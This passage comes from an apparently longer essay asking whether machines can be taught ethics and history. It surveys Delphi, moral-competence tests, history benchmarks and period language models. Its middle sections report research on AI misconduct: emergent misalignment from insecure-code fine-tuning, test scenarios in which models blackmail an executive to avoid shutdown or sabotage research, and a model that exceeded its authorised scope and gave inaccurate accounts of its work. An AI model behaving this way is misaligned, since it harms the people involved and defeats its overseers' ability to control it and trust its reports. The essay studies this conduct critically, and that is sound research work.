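- follow somebody else's explanation of why it is wrong, and give one in your own words
- conclude that it is wrong from the fact that she hasn't agreed
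- supply that reason if someone tells you only that it is wrong
- do the same in similar cases, such as reading the messages on her phone.

This ability-based account comes close to describing teachability in ethics. Hills gives the example of Eleanor, who enjoys meat until a friend she has good reason to trust tells her that eating it is wrong. Eleanor believes her friend and doesn't think about it further. She may well know that eating meat is wrong, but she doesn't understand why, so she can't justify her view or work out what to think about leather.

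Paulina Sliwa argued in 2012 that people often ask friends for moral advice, and that it is usually sensible to do so. For many purposes a correct verdict is enough. An employee who wonders whether to declare a supplier's gift needs the right answer more than a theory of bribery, and a program that flagged such gifts would be useful even if it understood nothing. But it makes sense to trust a source only in cases like those where it has been reliable, and someone who has only the verdicts can't tell when a new case is too different. Verdicts may also affect other people, who can reasonably ask for the reasons, as a patient might after a hospital turns them down for a kidney.

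### Delphi

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained Delphi, a language model with 11 billion weights, on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements of everyday situations. On situations it had not seen, Delphi matched the crowd's verdict 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, which had no such training.

Some of Delphi's distinctions were impressive. It rated killing a bear as acceptable to save a child, but not to please a child. It labelled throwing a metal ball dangerous and throwing a meatball rude. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* adds that Delphi rated ignoring a call from one's boss as bad, except during a meeting.

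Some of Delphi's other distinctions made no moral sense. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* repeats two examples from Jiang and colleagues' own list of failures. Delphi called torturing a cat "in secret" cruel, but called it okay "if others don't see it". It also called genocide okay "if it creates jobs". Visitors found many more failures once the public got access. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi called it okay to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children, but wasteful to spend $15 billion. The website had a disclaimer within days, and soon required visitors to accept conditions before asking anything.

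The cat example is the most revealing because doing something in secret and doing it where others don't see it are the same thing, so Delphi's answer of "cruel" can't have reliably depended on the cat's suffering. One possible explanation is that people often use "if" to introduce a good excuse, and Delphi had learned to accept whatever followed it. On Hills's account, Delphi failed to apply the same reason to a similar case. The test on which Delphi scored 92.8% couldn't detect this failure because its situations came from the same collection as the training examples, and people rarely write about situations such as committing genocide to create jobs.

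In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) objected to the project itself as well as to its mistakes. They made four main points:

1. Many of the judgements weren't moral ones. Delphi said it was bad to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy, which is a matter of health.
2. Much of the material came from Reddit, including a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Where the underlying collections recorded who the judges were, most were white and American.
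3. Jiang and colleagues called Delphi descriptive, meaning that it reports what people think. But a system that replies "you shouldn't" is telling its user what to do.
4. Ethics develops through argument and dissent, so an average of today's opinions can't replace it. Nobody can hold Delphi responsible for its answers, either.

Jiang and colleagues conceded that Delphi was biased and inconsistent, and that its norms were mainly those of English speakers in the United States. In a revised version of their paper, they answered the wider criticism by appealing to the philosopher John Rawls, who held that ethics has to "work from both ends", sometimes changing a theory to fit common moral opinions and sometimes rejecting opinions that conflict with justice. In their view, Delphi was a start on the first half. They also argued that AI systems were already screening job applications and driving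 cars, so leaving them with no moral sense was not a neutral choice. In the journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), Jiang, Hwang and colleagues note that millions of people already use chatbots to help them make decisions.

The point about existing systems is fair, but the appeal to Rawls shows what Delphi lacked. In Rawls's procedure, a person who notices a conflict between two of her judgements gives one of them up, and Delphi had no way to do this. A critic could point out that it had contradicted itself about the cat, but could act on this only by adding more examples to the training data, so Delphi could be trained but hardly taught.

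### Moral answers and moral competence

Current language models give reasons, often good ones. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues that they are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human, and invites doubters to test the best models on their own dilemmas. In UAB Reporter (2026), the philosopher Joshua May says that many people in recent studies preferred an AI's ethical reasoning to that of the *New York Times*'s Ethicist column.

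These comparisons usually use descriptions of dilemmas in which someone has already picked out what matters. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could do this themselves. They scored models on five things: identifying the morally relevant features, weighting them, stating the reasons those features provide, reaching a coherent judgement, and noticing when more information is needed. On the usual kind of short story, models generally did better than people without training in ethics. When the researchers buried the relevant features among irrelevant details, several models did worse than people. McDowell would have expected this, since he thought ethics is mostly a matter of seeing what a situation calls for.

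Models also seem weak at weighing competing considerations. *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) presents a benchmark for how models reason about moral problems. According to *How LLMs Reason About Morality (Not Like You)*, the models averaged 77.5% on avoiding harmful recommendations and 41.5% on weighing competing considerations and justifying the trade-off. A model can do well on the first measure by being cautious. The second score depends on what the model writes down, so it may underrate a model that weighs considerations sensibly without explaining how.

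Models can also change their verdict for no reason. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers could depend on whether the options were labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral views didn't hold up. Even professional philosophers judge some dilemmas differently depending on which they read first, but the first dilemma at least gives them something to compare with the second, which a label doesn't.

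In 2026 Julia Haas and colleagues, several of them at Google DeepMind, proposed in *Nature* that testers should distinguish moral performance from moral competence. A model shows moral performance if it gives morally appropriate answers, and it has moral competence if it gives them because of morally relevant considerations. Haas and her colleagues describe three obstacles to telling the two apart.

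They call the first the facsimile problem. A model's training data includes the standard dilemmas and what philosophers wrote about them, so the model may be imitating moral reasoning from that data. They propose testing models with new cases that resemble familiar ones in misleading ways. One case, as UAB Reporter summarises it, involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. Presumably the sperm donor is the man's own father, which would make the man his child's half-brother. A model that relies on resemblance might object that this is incest, although no relatives have had sex.

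The second obstacle is that many considerations bear on a moral question and others don't. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues want testers to vary both kinds of detail in the same question. A competent model will change its answer when the lie is for a surprise party, but not when only the day changes. To test for Hills's abilities, testers could also ask for the reason each time and check that it changes when the answer does.

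Moral views also differ among cultures, and even a well-designed question can't avoid this problem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this third problem slightly differently, as one model's ability to answer from several incompatible moral standpoints without holding any of them. A good ethics teacher can also argue from several standpoints in a seminar, but her students can usually find out what she thinks.

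May doesn't believe current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be. The proposal leaves the question open because it describes how to test for competence but reports no results that would settle it. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, reviewed 69 papers published from 2020 to 2025 and found that most looked at whether models match people's verdicts. Work on alternatives has started. For example, *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes testing whether a model's moral judgements have the right structure, without comparing them with a human baseline. That would help with cultural differences, but a consistent egoist's judgements can also be very well structured.

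### What bad conduct teaches

All of this concerns what models say about ethics. Training can also change what they do, and sometimes far beyond the subject of the lesson. Aristotle thought that people become unjust by doing unjust acts, and in 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found something similar in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from the year before. They fine-tuned it on 6,000 requests for help with a program. In every lesson the assistant supplied code with a security flaw and didn't mention the flaw. Afterwards the model sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or expressed a willingness to kill people, in conversations that had nothing to do with code. They called this emergent misalignment. ("Misalignment" is the usual word for a model acting against what its developers intend.)

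How often it happened depends on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 20% on eight questions Betley and colleagues selected afterwards for their interesting answers, and 6% on 48 questions they fixed beforehand.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises two controls from the original study. Fine-tuning on secure code didn't have the effect, so programming lessons in general weren't the cause. Fine-tuning on insecure code didn't have the effect either when the user had asked for the code as teaching material. Giving insecure code to someone who wants an example is helpful, but slipping it to someone who wants a working program is deceitful. The model apparently learned from what the act showed about the assistant, and not only from the code.

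Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI later extended this to other subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they trained copies of GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other topics. All the sets of bad advice caused misalignment, and the corresponding sets of good advice didn't. When a user needed money quickly, the copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice.

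Wang and colleagues then compared the model's internal activity before and after the training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into many separate patterns, and found one they called a "toxic persona". Adding this pattern to the original model's activity made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from a misaligned model's activity made that model behave better. Some reasoning models that had been rewarded for bad advice wrote that they were playing a "bad boy".

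That last result came from training by reward. A reward is a single number, and as Turing pointed out, a pupil can't get much information from those. The rewards can't have described a villain who likes bank robbery, so the model must already have had that persona. To look for the source, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for whatever most strongly activated such patterns in four other models. They found recurring stories about villains and domination.

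When a model trained to write insecure code goes on to praise Nazis, it has connected things that have little in common except that they are bad. This could be a sign of moral understanding, since understanding is supposed to be a grasp of connections. But the model could have learned from stories what villains are like without grasping what makes any of their acts wrong. The pattern is more typical of fiction, where wicked characters tend to be wicked in every way, than of real people, who seldom go on to admire Hitler after cutting corners at work.

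The effect is also less general than it first seemed. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on 12 models with publicly available weights, training each twice on insecure code and twice on secure code. Only two became misaligned both times they were trained on insecure code, and both had more than 200 billion weights. When misalignment did appear, the models had on average already learned 93% of the coding task, so a developer could often avoid it by stopping training early.

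Wang and colleagues reported that training a misaligned model on about 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment entirely. But Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, showed that such training can hide misalignment without removing it. They trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and honest conversation. The models could then give good answers to the usual test questions but still give misaligned ones when the prompt asked them to format the answer as a piece of code.

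Mixing good and bad examples had a similar result. In one experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish and contained poison, while the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a question described someone bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching-material control data also became misaligned when a question mentioned an educational purpose, even though that control had earlier appeared free of misalignment.

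This clearly fails Aristotle's requirement of a settled character. It is also a reason to distrust a good record in ethics, because a model may behave perfectly in every test and then behave badly when someone mentions the sea. People's conduct also varies with circumstances. Many are less honest with the tax office than with their friends, but that difference is related to what they stand to gain, unlike the model's response to a mention of the sea.

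### Teaching the reasons

If lessons in bad conduct can spread so far, we can hope that lessons in good conduct do too. The best evidence so far comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) started from fictional scenarios in which a model can achieve a goal by doing something wrong. In one, the model reads in a company's emails that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair, which gives it a chance to blackmail him. The other scenarios involved sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, took the unethical option in 22% of runs on average.

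The obvious remedy was to show it how to behave. The researchers had a model respond to thousands of similar temptations, kept the responses in which it resisted, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. In other versions, they changed what the responses said about why:

| Further training | Unethical actions afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Resisting them and reasoning about ethics and values | about 3% |
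| The same, with nearly three times as much material | about 1% |
| Advising users on their own dilemmas, with a small fraction of the material | about 1% |

In the advice lessons, a user described a situation in which bending the rules would achieve something reasonable, and the model gave a careful answer. The model never faced a temptation itself, yet the training transferred from giving advice to a very different task, acting alone with access to a company's email. The training on temptations transferred less well. It brought the blackmail rate of a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, close to zero, but that model still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than its successors, which had the newer kinds of training.

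The reasons therefore seem to account for most of the effect. Another result supports this. To prepare the advice, a model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, which the company calls a constitution. When the researchers left out that step, the rate of unethical actions was 19%, so lessons about ethical dilemmas weren't enough without good answers.

The researchers also taught the principles directly, with the method Slocum and colleagues used to implant false facts. They fine-tuned models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which an AI behaves admirably. In the best case this reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Putting the documents before the training on conduct also helped. That order would have surprised Aristotle, who thought reasons were wasted on people who hadn't first acquired good habits.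 But the model had already read a great deal about good and bad conduct, so it already had "the that" when this training began.

Other Anthropic researchers propose teaching a model what a specification says, and the reasons behind it, before showing it any examples. They argue that examples alone may fail because they leave open what the model should do in other situations, which is the sceptic's point about "plus" and "quus". A model that has declined to blackmail Kyle a thousand times may have learned to respect people's privacy, or only to be careful around executives. Giving the model the reason rules out some of the wrong ways to generalize.

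The experiment doesn't quite show that Claude has been taught ethics in the sense that matters here. A fair test would give another copy of the model equally fluent but bad reasons for the same good conduct. If that copy improved just as much, the improvement would come from deliberating at length or from sounding conscientious. The 19% suggests that quality matters, though the rewriting could have improved several things at once. Models may also get better at noticing that a scenario is a test. The same company did the training, designed most of the tests and wrote the standard for good answers, so an independent replication would be very valuable.

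A comment on the forum post *Claude is now alignment pretrained* makes a related objection, that nobody knows whether the model learned the values or only something correlated with them. Kutasov and colleagues found that models that recalled the constitution better also tended to behave better, as one would expect if they had done more than memorise it. Yet the models answered differently when asked "what does Claude think" than when asked "what do you think". Aristotle remarked that beginners can string the right words together before they know what they are saying, because the knowledge has to become part of them.

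### Knowing better

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to bring out in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In internal tests the model sometimes went beyond the task it had permission for without checking back. It also sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and did so more than its predecessor.

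Any recent language model can explain why an assistant should ask before exceeding its instructions, and GPT-6.1 Astra presumably could too. When people break a norm they can explain, we don't usually conclude that they didn't really understand it, though that may seem the obvious conclusion about a model. In a survey that Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust published in 2014, 60% of professors of ethics said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of the ethicists had eaten some at their last evening meal, not far below the 45% of professors outside philosophy. Few people would say that the ethicists don't understand the arguments about meat, even though someone who understands them less well may have stopped eating it.

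Philosophers disagree about whether someone who fails to act on moral reasons can fully understand them. Nothing on Hills's list requires people to act on the reasons they can give, so on her account the ethicists can understand perfectly well. McDowell thought that a virtuous person's view of a situation is enough to move her to act, and that someone who fails to act doesn't see it in quite the same way. Aristotle compared people who act against their knowledge to drunks reciting the verses of Empedocles, and also to a city that has good laws but doesn't use them. The second comparison seems closer to a model with a written specification.

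Weak motivation, the usual explanation in people, may not fit GPT-6.1 Astra either. The ethicist at dinner has an appetite that conflicts with her judgement. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had improved at persisting with difficult tasks, and that OpenAI faced a trade-off between persistence and staying within authorised limits. So training may have strengthened both the habit of finishing the job and the habit of asking first, but the habit of finishing the job proved stronger. An employee whose manager praises results and never asks about permissions can end up the same way, and we would blame the manager's training as much as the employee's character or understanding.

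A more mundane possibility is that the model accepts the norm but fails to notice that it applies. "Stay within scope" is as hard to codify as any norm McDowell discusses, because people who ask for a bug fix don't list every file the fix may touch. The model would then know the rule and the reason for it but fail to see what the case requires, which would still be a gap in understanding.

A tester could separate some of these explanations by stopping the model just before it takes an unauthorised step and asking whether it has permission. If it wrongly says yes, it has misread the situation. If it says no but takes the step anyway once the tester resumes the run, it recognises the limit and something else is causing the behaviour. The question may act as a reminder, so the tester should run some copies without it. The inaccurate reports are also evidence. A model that simply loses track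 of its work should misreport permitted and forbidden steps about equally often, whereas one that mainly leaves out the forbidden steps can evidently tell them apart.

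## Can a machine be taught history?

In January 49 BC, Julius Caesar started a civil war by leading a legion across the Rubicon, a small river in northern Italy that marked the edge of his province. A machine can learn this as easily as it learns that Daphne Barrington directed a film. Someone who understands history should also be able to say why Caesar crossed. Nobody can ask him, the way a tester can stop a model just before it acts and ask what it is doing. Philosophers also disagree about what kind of answer the question calls for.

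### Thinking Caesar's thoughts

R. G. Collingwood, an Oxford philosopher and historian of Roman Britain, gave the most demanding account of historical understanding in *The Idea of History* (1946). He argued that a past action has an outside and an inside. When Caesar crossed the Rubicon, the outside was the movement of him and his men across a river, and the inside was what he was thinking, which included defying the law of the Republic. Historians want to know the inside, and Collingwood held that they do this by re-thinking the thought for themselves. A historian who reads a Roman emperor's edict has to picture the situation the emperor faced, consider the alternatives, and work through the reasons for choosing as he did. Someone who can only translate the words doesn't yet know what the edict means as history.

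Collingwood argued that historians can rethink the thoughts of people in the past because thoughts, unlike sensations, can recur. If you follow Euclid's proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, then go through it again an hour later, you have thought the same thing twice. He saw no reason why a gap of two thousand years and a different thinker should make it a different thought. According to Robson's *Acts of Thought and Re-enactment in Collingwood's Philosophy of History* (2024), Collingwood meant that the act of thinking itself revives, not just its content. Philosophers have mostly ignored or rejected this stronger claim. A historian seems to need only the weaker claim that she can follow the same reasons to the same decision.

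The usual objection to re-thinking is that much of history did not consist of anyone's thoughts. No one planned the Black Death or sixteenth-century inflation, and people also act from panic or habit. Dray, in *Collingwood's Historical Individualism*, reports that some critics accept re-thinking for cases like Caesar's crossing but reject it as a general theory of history, while others find it incoherent even in those cases. A historian may also attribute to Caesar a thought he never had. Collingwood answered that the historian must argue from evidence, as a detective does.

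On this account a machine would have to set out the situation as Caesar saw it, the choices he had and the reasons for each. That is close to following an explanation, so a teachable machine might manage it. Collingwood left feelings out of what the historian revives, so a lack of feeling wouldn't stop a machine from doing this, though it would stop it from being moved by a song. He would hardly have agreed that a machine thinks at all, but that doubt applies as much to a machine's grasp of Euclid's proof as to its grasp of Caesar's reasons.

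### Laws and stories

Carl Hempel, a German-born philosopher of science, argued that history doesn't need its own kind of explanation. In a 1942 article, which *Hempel after 70 years* (2012) quotes, he held that general laws "have quite analogous functions in history and in the natural sciences". Hempel thought we explain an event by deducing it from earlier conditions and laws. For example, a car radiator cracked overnight because it was full of water, the temperature fell below freezing, and water expands when it freezes. Historians leave their laws unstated. If they say that farmers left the Dust Bowl for California because drought had ruined them, they assume that people tend to move where living conditions are better. Hempel called most such explanations sketches that still need to be filled in.

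For Caesar, the law might be that a general who is about to lose his army to his enemies will march on his own capital. Sulla did so in 88 BC. But most Roman governors gave up their armies quietly, and Pompey disbanded his in 62 BC. One can add conditions until the law fits Caesar, but it may then fit nobody else. William Dray made this kind of objection in *The Doctrine of Implicit Law*. He granted that there is some point in saying historical explanations need laws, but denied that an explanation is incomplete until someone has stated and verified the law.

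A machine should do well by Hempel's standard if history has regularities to find, because finding regularities is what training does best. Hempel also thought that a complete explanation of an event could have been used to predict it, if someone had known the explanation in time. So one could test the machine on events that were not in its training data.

Other philosophers hold that historians explain by telling a story. Arthur Danto pointed out in 1965 that nobody alive in 1618 could have known that the Thirty Years War began that year. Even an imagined ideal chronicler, who writes down everything as it happens, including what people are thinking, could not have recorded that fact. Understanding history therefore includes seeing events in light of later ones. Hayden White added that a historian can tell the same events as a tragedy or as a comedy, which makes it hard to say what would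 make one story right, beyond agreeing with the sources.

Language models write stories easily, so a good story from one is weak evidence that it understands anything. Training on finished histories also leaves out much of the work behind them. Historians rarely publish the letters that turned out to be irrelevant, or the explanations they abandoned partway through their research.

### The Seshat test

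The best-known test of what models know about the past is Hauser, Kondor and colleagues' *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, from 2024. It uses Seshat, a databank researchers built to test theories about how societies develop, for example through farming or war. The test draws on 36,000 entries about some 600 societies, mostly from between 4000 BC and AD 1850. Each question gives a society, a period and a feature, such as writing, and offers four answers: present, absent, inferred present and inferred absent. "Inferred" means that experts relied on indirect evidence because direct evidence is thin.

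"Present" is the right answer to 47% of the questions, so a model could get 47% right by always choosing it. Hauser and colleagues therefore averaged the accuracy over the four answers, which lowers the score for that strategy to 25%. The best of seven models, GPT-4-Turbo, scored 46.0%. Models of the same name had scored 95.8% on high-school questions in world history. When the only choices were "present" and "absent", the best score was 63.2%, against 50% for guessing, so the fine distinction about evidence wasn't the main difficulty.

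GPT-4-Turbo did best on Latin America (49.2%) and worst on Oceania (38.0%) and sub-Saharan Africa (42.6%). Its score for Europe, 44.4%, was slightly below its average. It also did better on the remote past, scoring 55.3% for 8000 to 6000 BC and 38.7% for the years after 1500. Hauser and colleagues suggest that models cope well with the limited knowledge of early periods but struggle with more complex later ones. A simpler possibility is that answers about early periods are easier to guess, because no society had courts or cavalry in 7000 BC.

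The paper concludes that models fall short of experts, but no experts took the test. A specialist on the Inca might do badly on questions about Iceland. Experts had reviewed only 14,000 of the entries, though Hauser and colleagues expect review to change fewer than 5% of the rest.

These are old models, and there appear to be no published scores for current ones. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* page still lists seven models, with Llama 3.1 and GPT-4-Turbo at the top. Their plain accuracy is about 53%, not much better than the lazy pupil's 47%. Even a perfect score would show only that a model knows what Seshat contains, which is closer to LOOK-UP than to any of the three accounts of historical explanation.

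### Questions about evidence

*Benchmarking as Source Criticism* (Hutchinson, 2026) compares five history tests and finds that models did far worse when the questions were new to them, covered the whole world or required written answers. Hutchinson concludes that current models can't reason historically. The results of a larger test don't fully support this conclusion.

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Act as Historians?*, had historians write 400 questions about the examinations that selected China's officials for over 1,300 years. Some require the meaning of a term or a set of facts, and others require an argument. Each question has a list of about 27 things a good answer should contain. Harder items earn more marks, and errors lose marks. An answer that earns 20 of 50 possible marks and loses 4 for errors scores 32%. The best of 18 models averaged 28.14%, and GPT-5.2 scored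 14.08% when allowed to reason first.

The models had particular trouble with what Gao and colleagues call viewpoint integration. Most met between 2% and 12% of the requirements for it, and the best met 23%. Gao and colleagues take this to mean that models can't reconcile conflicting records. But fewer than 1% of all the requirements are of this kind, and some of them may only call for a survey of what scholars have said, which a model might not give unless told to.

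The low scores also depend heavily on the instructions. With a prompt that asked for professional work, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 12.99 to 26.01, and the best model reached 36.10. So part of what the models lacked was an idea of what the examiners wanted. Thinking longer helped little. (*Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) says that nobody had systematically compared models with and without reasoning on historical tasks, but these results include such pairs. Gemini 3 Pro scored 26.71 without it and 26.73 with it.)

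About 20 history professors and doctoral students also took the test, some with books and some without. The best models were competitive with them on questions that required an argument. On questions about terms and facts, the models were far behind the historians who had books. This is nearly the opposite of the usual complaint that models know the facts but can't reason about them. However, another language model graded the answers, and its grades correlated with historians' at 0.77, so it may have scored fluent arguments too highly. The test's sample essay question also contains an error, dating the 46th year of the Qianlong emperor's reign to 1749 instead of 1781.

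These questions still test what a model remembers. A historian who goes into an archive doesn't know the answer beforehand, and a few tests now put models in that position. *HistoRAG* (2026) describes a system that searches scanned volumes of local history before a language model answers. On 350 questions, the model got 8.6% right alone and 82.0% with the system's help, so it could hardly have been relying on memory. With the same help, it got only 48.5% right when a question required connecting several pieces of information. Its success on the other questions came mostly from finding the right page or running the right count.

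Machines now have less trouble reading historical documents. On the Humanities Data Benchmark, which RISE runs at the University of Basel, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both score about 83 at extracting authors, dates and similar details from such documents. A careful clerk could do the same without knowing why the documents matter.

Some evidence suggests that models can interpret sources as well. *The leading AI models are now good historians*, an early 2025 post on the historian's blog Res Obscura, describes giving models sources such as a strange medical text from eighteenth-century Mexico, with no context. The historian was impressed by their analysis. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) stressed that the models had the original sources in the prompt and weren't answering from memory, so their poor recall of facts doesn't count against the result. But one historian chose the examples,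 and the results were not scored or compared with a control.

*How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) looks at passages that people and a model classified differently. Close reading showed how even recent models can misread a source when they see it out of context. The context was often in books and archives that nobody had digitised, or behind a paywall. The paper accepts that the comparison is unequal, because the close reader used material the model never had. A graduate student who had seen only the same passage might have made the same mistake, but she could have looked up the context.

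A historian also has to resist bad accounts of the evidence. *Preserving Historical Truth* pairs accurate and distorted accounts of 500 contested events from 45 countries, and asks about each event in 11 ways. The medium-sized models it tested sometimes repeated the distortion, and how often they did so depended partly on how the question was asked.

### Models from before the war

All these models know how the story ends. A person in July 1914 didn't know that a world war was coming, but a model trained on the web has read about it thousands of times. Several groups have therefore trained models only on texts from before a chosen date:

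| Model | Latest text | Size (weights) | Training text (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1914 | 1914 | 774 million | 26.5 billion |
| Ranke-4B | 1913 to 1946, in different versions | 4 billion | 80 billion |
| TypewriterLM | before 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion |

The figures for Ranke-4B come from *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which adds Polish models trained on text from before 1918. Engineers have to train such a model from scratch because fine-tuning can't reliably remove what a model has already learned from later text. They collect books, newspapers, patents and other texts, discard anything dated after the cutoff, and train a network to predict the rest.

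Later knowledge can still get into the training texts. For example, a library may list a modern edition under the year of the first one, so the scan includes a modern editor's introduction and notes. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, filtered their texts heavily for this reason. They also wrote a test of 2,344 events to check that their model, TypewriterLM, has learned about events before its cutoff but not later ones.

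Modern ideas can also leak in when engineers train a model that continues text to answer questions, because the examples of good answers usually come from modern people or modern models. TypewriterLM's answers were limited to words found in the historical documents, which keeps out "teenager" but not modern opinions expressed in old words. According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, talkie learned to answer from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias. But a present-day language model then judged its answers during further training, so it could have rewarded present-day tastes.

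Even without leaks, these models don't belong to a particular year. When asked who is president of the United States, talkie may say Herbert Hoover, which was right in 1930. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* reports that it may also say "Mr. Buchanan", with Lincoln expected to follow, which was right seventy years earlier. Some of its etiquette advice also sounds more like Buchanan's time than Hoover's. Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026) prints a sample in which talkie advises a gentleman to leave his card and to call no more than once a fortnight in winter.

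Such models are useful for questions about hindsight. *Introducing talkie* presents the model as a way to find out which habits of language models come from the web, and its makers trained a second model of the same design on modern text for comparison. According to Willison's summary of their plans, they have also measured the probability the model assigns to short descriptions of events after 1930. This is nearly the test that Hempel's view requires. But a high probability can be misleading. A model trained on text up to 1913 would assign a high probability to "war breaks out in the Balkans" because newspapers had printed it in 1912.

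### The voice and the period

Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, who developed Ranke-4B, write in *History LLMs* of giving the past a voice. The voice is the easy part to reproduce. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found GPT-1914 much better than a modern model at period style. Asked to continue a passage on photography, GPT-1914 wrote confidently about collodion and gelatine plates, then advised that "the exposure must not exceed one second at least". The passage sounds like a manual from 1900, but nobody could use it to take a photograph, because the exposure advice contradicts itself.

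Gao and colleagues' results show the same gap in a much stronger model. They asked models to write an essay as a Qing dynasty examination candidate would have, in the required eight-part form and avoiding taboo characters. Qwen3-Max got the top score on the essay, 87.08, but scored 17.71 on questions about the examinations. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, since essays earn marks for following rules that the question partly spells out. Still, writing like a candidate is evidently much easier than explaining the examination system.

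GPT-1914 is small, and a larger model might get the photography right too. It would then resemble a well-read person of 1900, who did understand a good deal about 1900. She knew without research which remarks gave offence and what a servant earned. But she would also have taken much of it for granted, and could not have said what was peculiar to her time. (She is also an unusual witness, because most people in 1900 published nothing.)

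Collingwood illustrated this difference with Nelson at Trafalgar, who refused to take off the medals that made him a target. The historian re-thinks Nelson's thought, but she doesn't face his decision, and she knows who won the battle. For Collingwood, that separation makes her work history rather than make-believe. At its best, a period model, trained only on texts from the time, can reproduce Nelson's thinking but lacks the historian's distance from it. A modern model is trained on both period texts and later histories, but Gao and colleagues found that most models fail to detect when a term changes its meaning from one period to another.

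Period models may turn out to be most valuable for testing whether a machine can be taught. A modern model's training data covers nearly every major historical event, whereas talkie's should contain nothing about the events of the 1930s. Its makers are already testing whether it can write computer programs after seeing a few examples. A tester could also tell it, in the prompt, that Germany invaded Poland in 1939 and that another world war followed. If talkie can be taught history, its account of earlier events should change as well. It should now be able to write that the peace treaty of 1919 lasted twenty years, which is the kind of sentence Danto's chronicler could not write.

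### Why did Caesar cross the Rubicon?

A recalled answer might be that Caesar crossed the Rubicon because his enemies meant to prosecute him. A governor in office was immune from trial, but the Senate had ordered Caesar to give up his army. Cato had sworn to take him to court, and Caesar wanted to go straight from his command to a second consulship. This explanation may be right, and many textbooks give it, so a model trained on textbooks will give it too.

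A source-based answer starts with the evidence for why Caesar crossed the Rubicon. The biographer Suetonius mentions Caesar's fear of prosecution and quotes him as saying, on the battlefield after his victory at Pharsalus, that he would have been condemned if he hadn't turned to his army. Suetonius wrote about 170 years later, but he took the remark from Asinius Pollio, who served under Caesar. In his own account of the war, Caesar says he was defending his standing and the rights of the tribunes, and doesn't mention the Rubicon. He was justifying himself, so he had reason to leave out a fear of the courts.

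In a letter written less than three weeks after the crossing, Cicero reports Caesar's terms for peace. If Pompey left for Spain and the troops in Italy disbanded, Caesar would hand over his provinces and come to Rome to stand for consul in person. That would have made him a private citizen, open to prosecution. A man whose main fear was a trial would hardly have made this offer unless he expected his enemies to refuse. The letter is one reason to think that Pompey's army worried him more than Cato's lawsuit. In 2007 the historian Robert Morstein-Marx argued that scholars had made too much of the fear of prosecution.

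Textbook training can also produce this answer, because scholars have been writing about these sources for centuries. To find out whether a model is reasoning from the letter, a tester could give identical copies of the model different versions of the text. One copy gets the real letter, another gets a version without the offer to stand in person, and a third gets a version dated a month earlier, before the crossing. The offer is stronger evidence in the third version than in the first, because Caesar could not yet have been using talks to gain time for his advance. If all three copies reach the same conclusion with the same confidence, the letter is not affecting their answers. A well-read model may spot the forgery, which would itself be good historical work, so an unpublished letter about a minor official would make a better test.

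A counterfactual answer describes what would have happened if something had been different. Suppose that in December 50 BC the Senate had promised Caesar immunity from prosecution but ordered him to give up his army while Pompey kept troops near Rome. Caesar would probably have accepted if he mainly feared a trial, but he would have refused if he mainly feared Pompey or could not bear to be the only one to disarm. Cicero's letter suggests Caesar would have refused.

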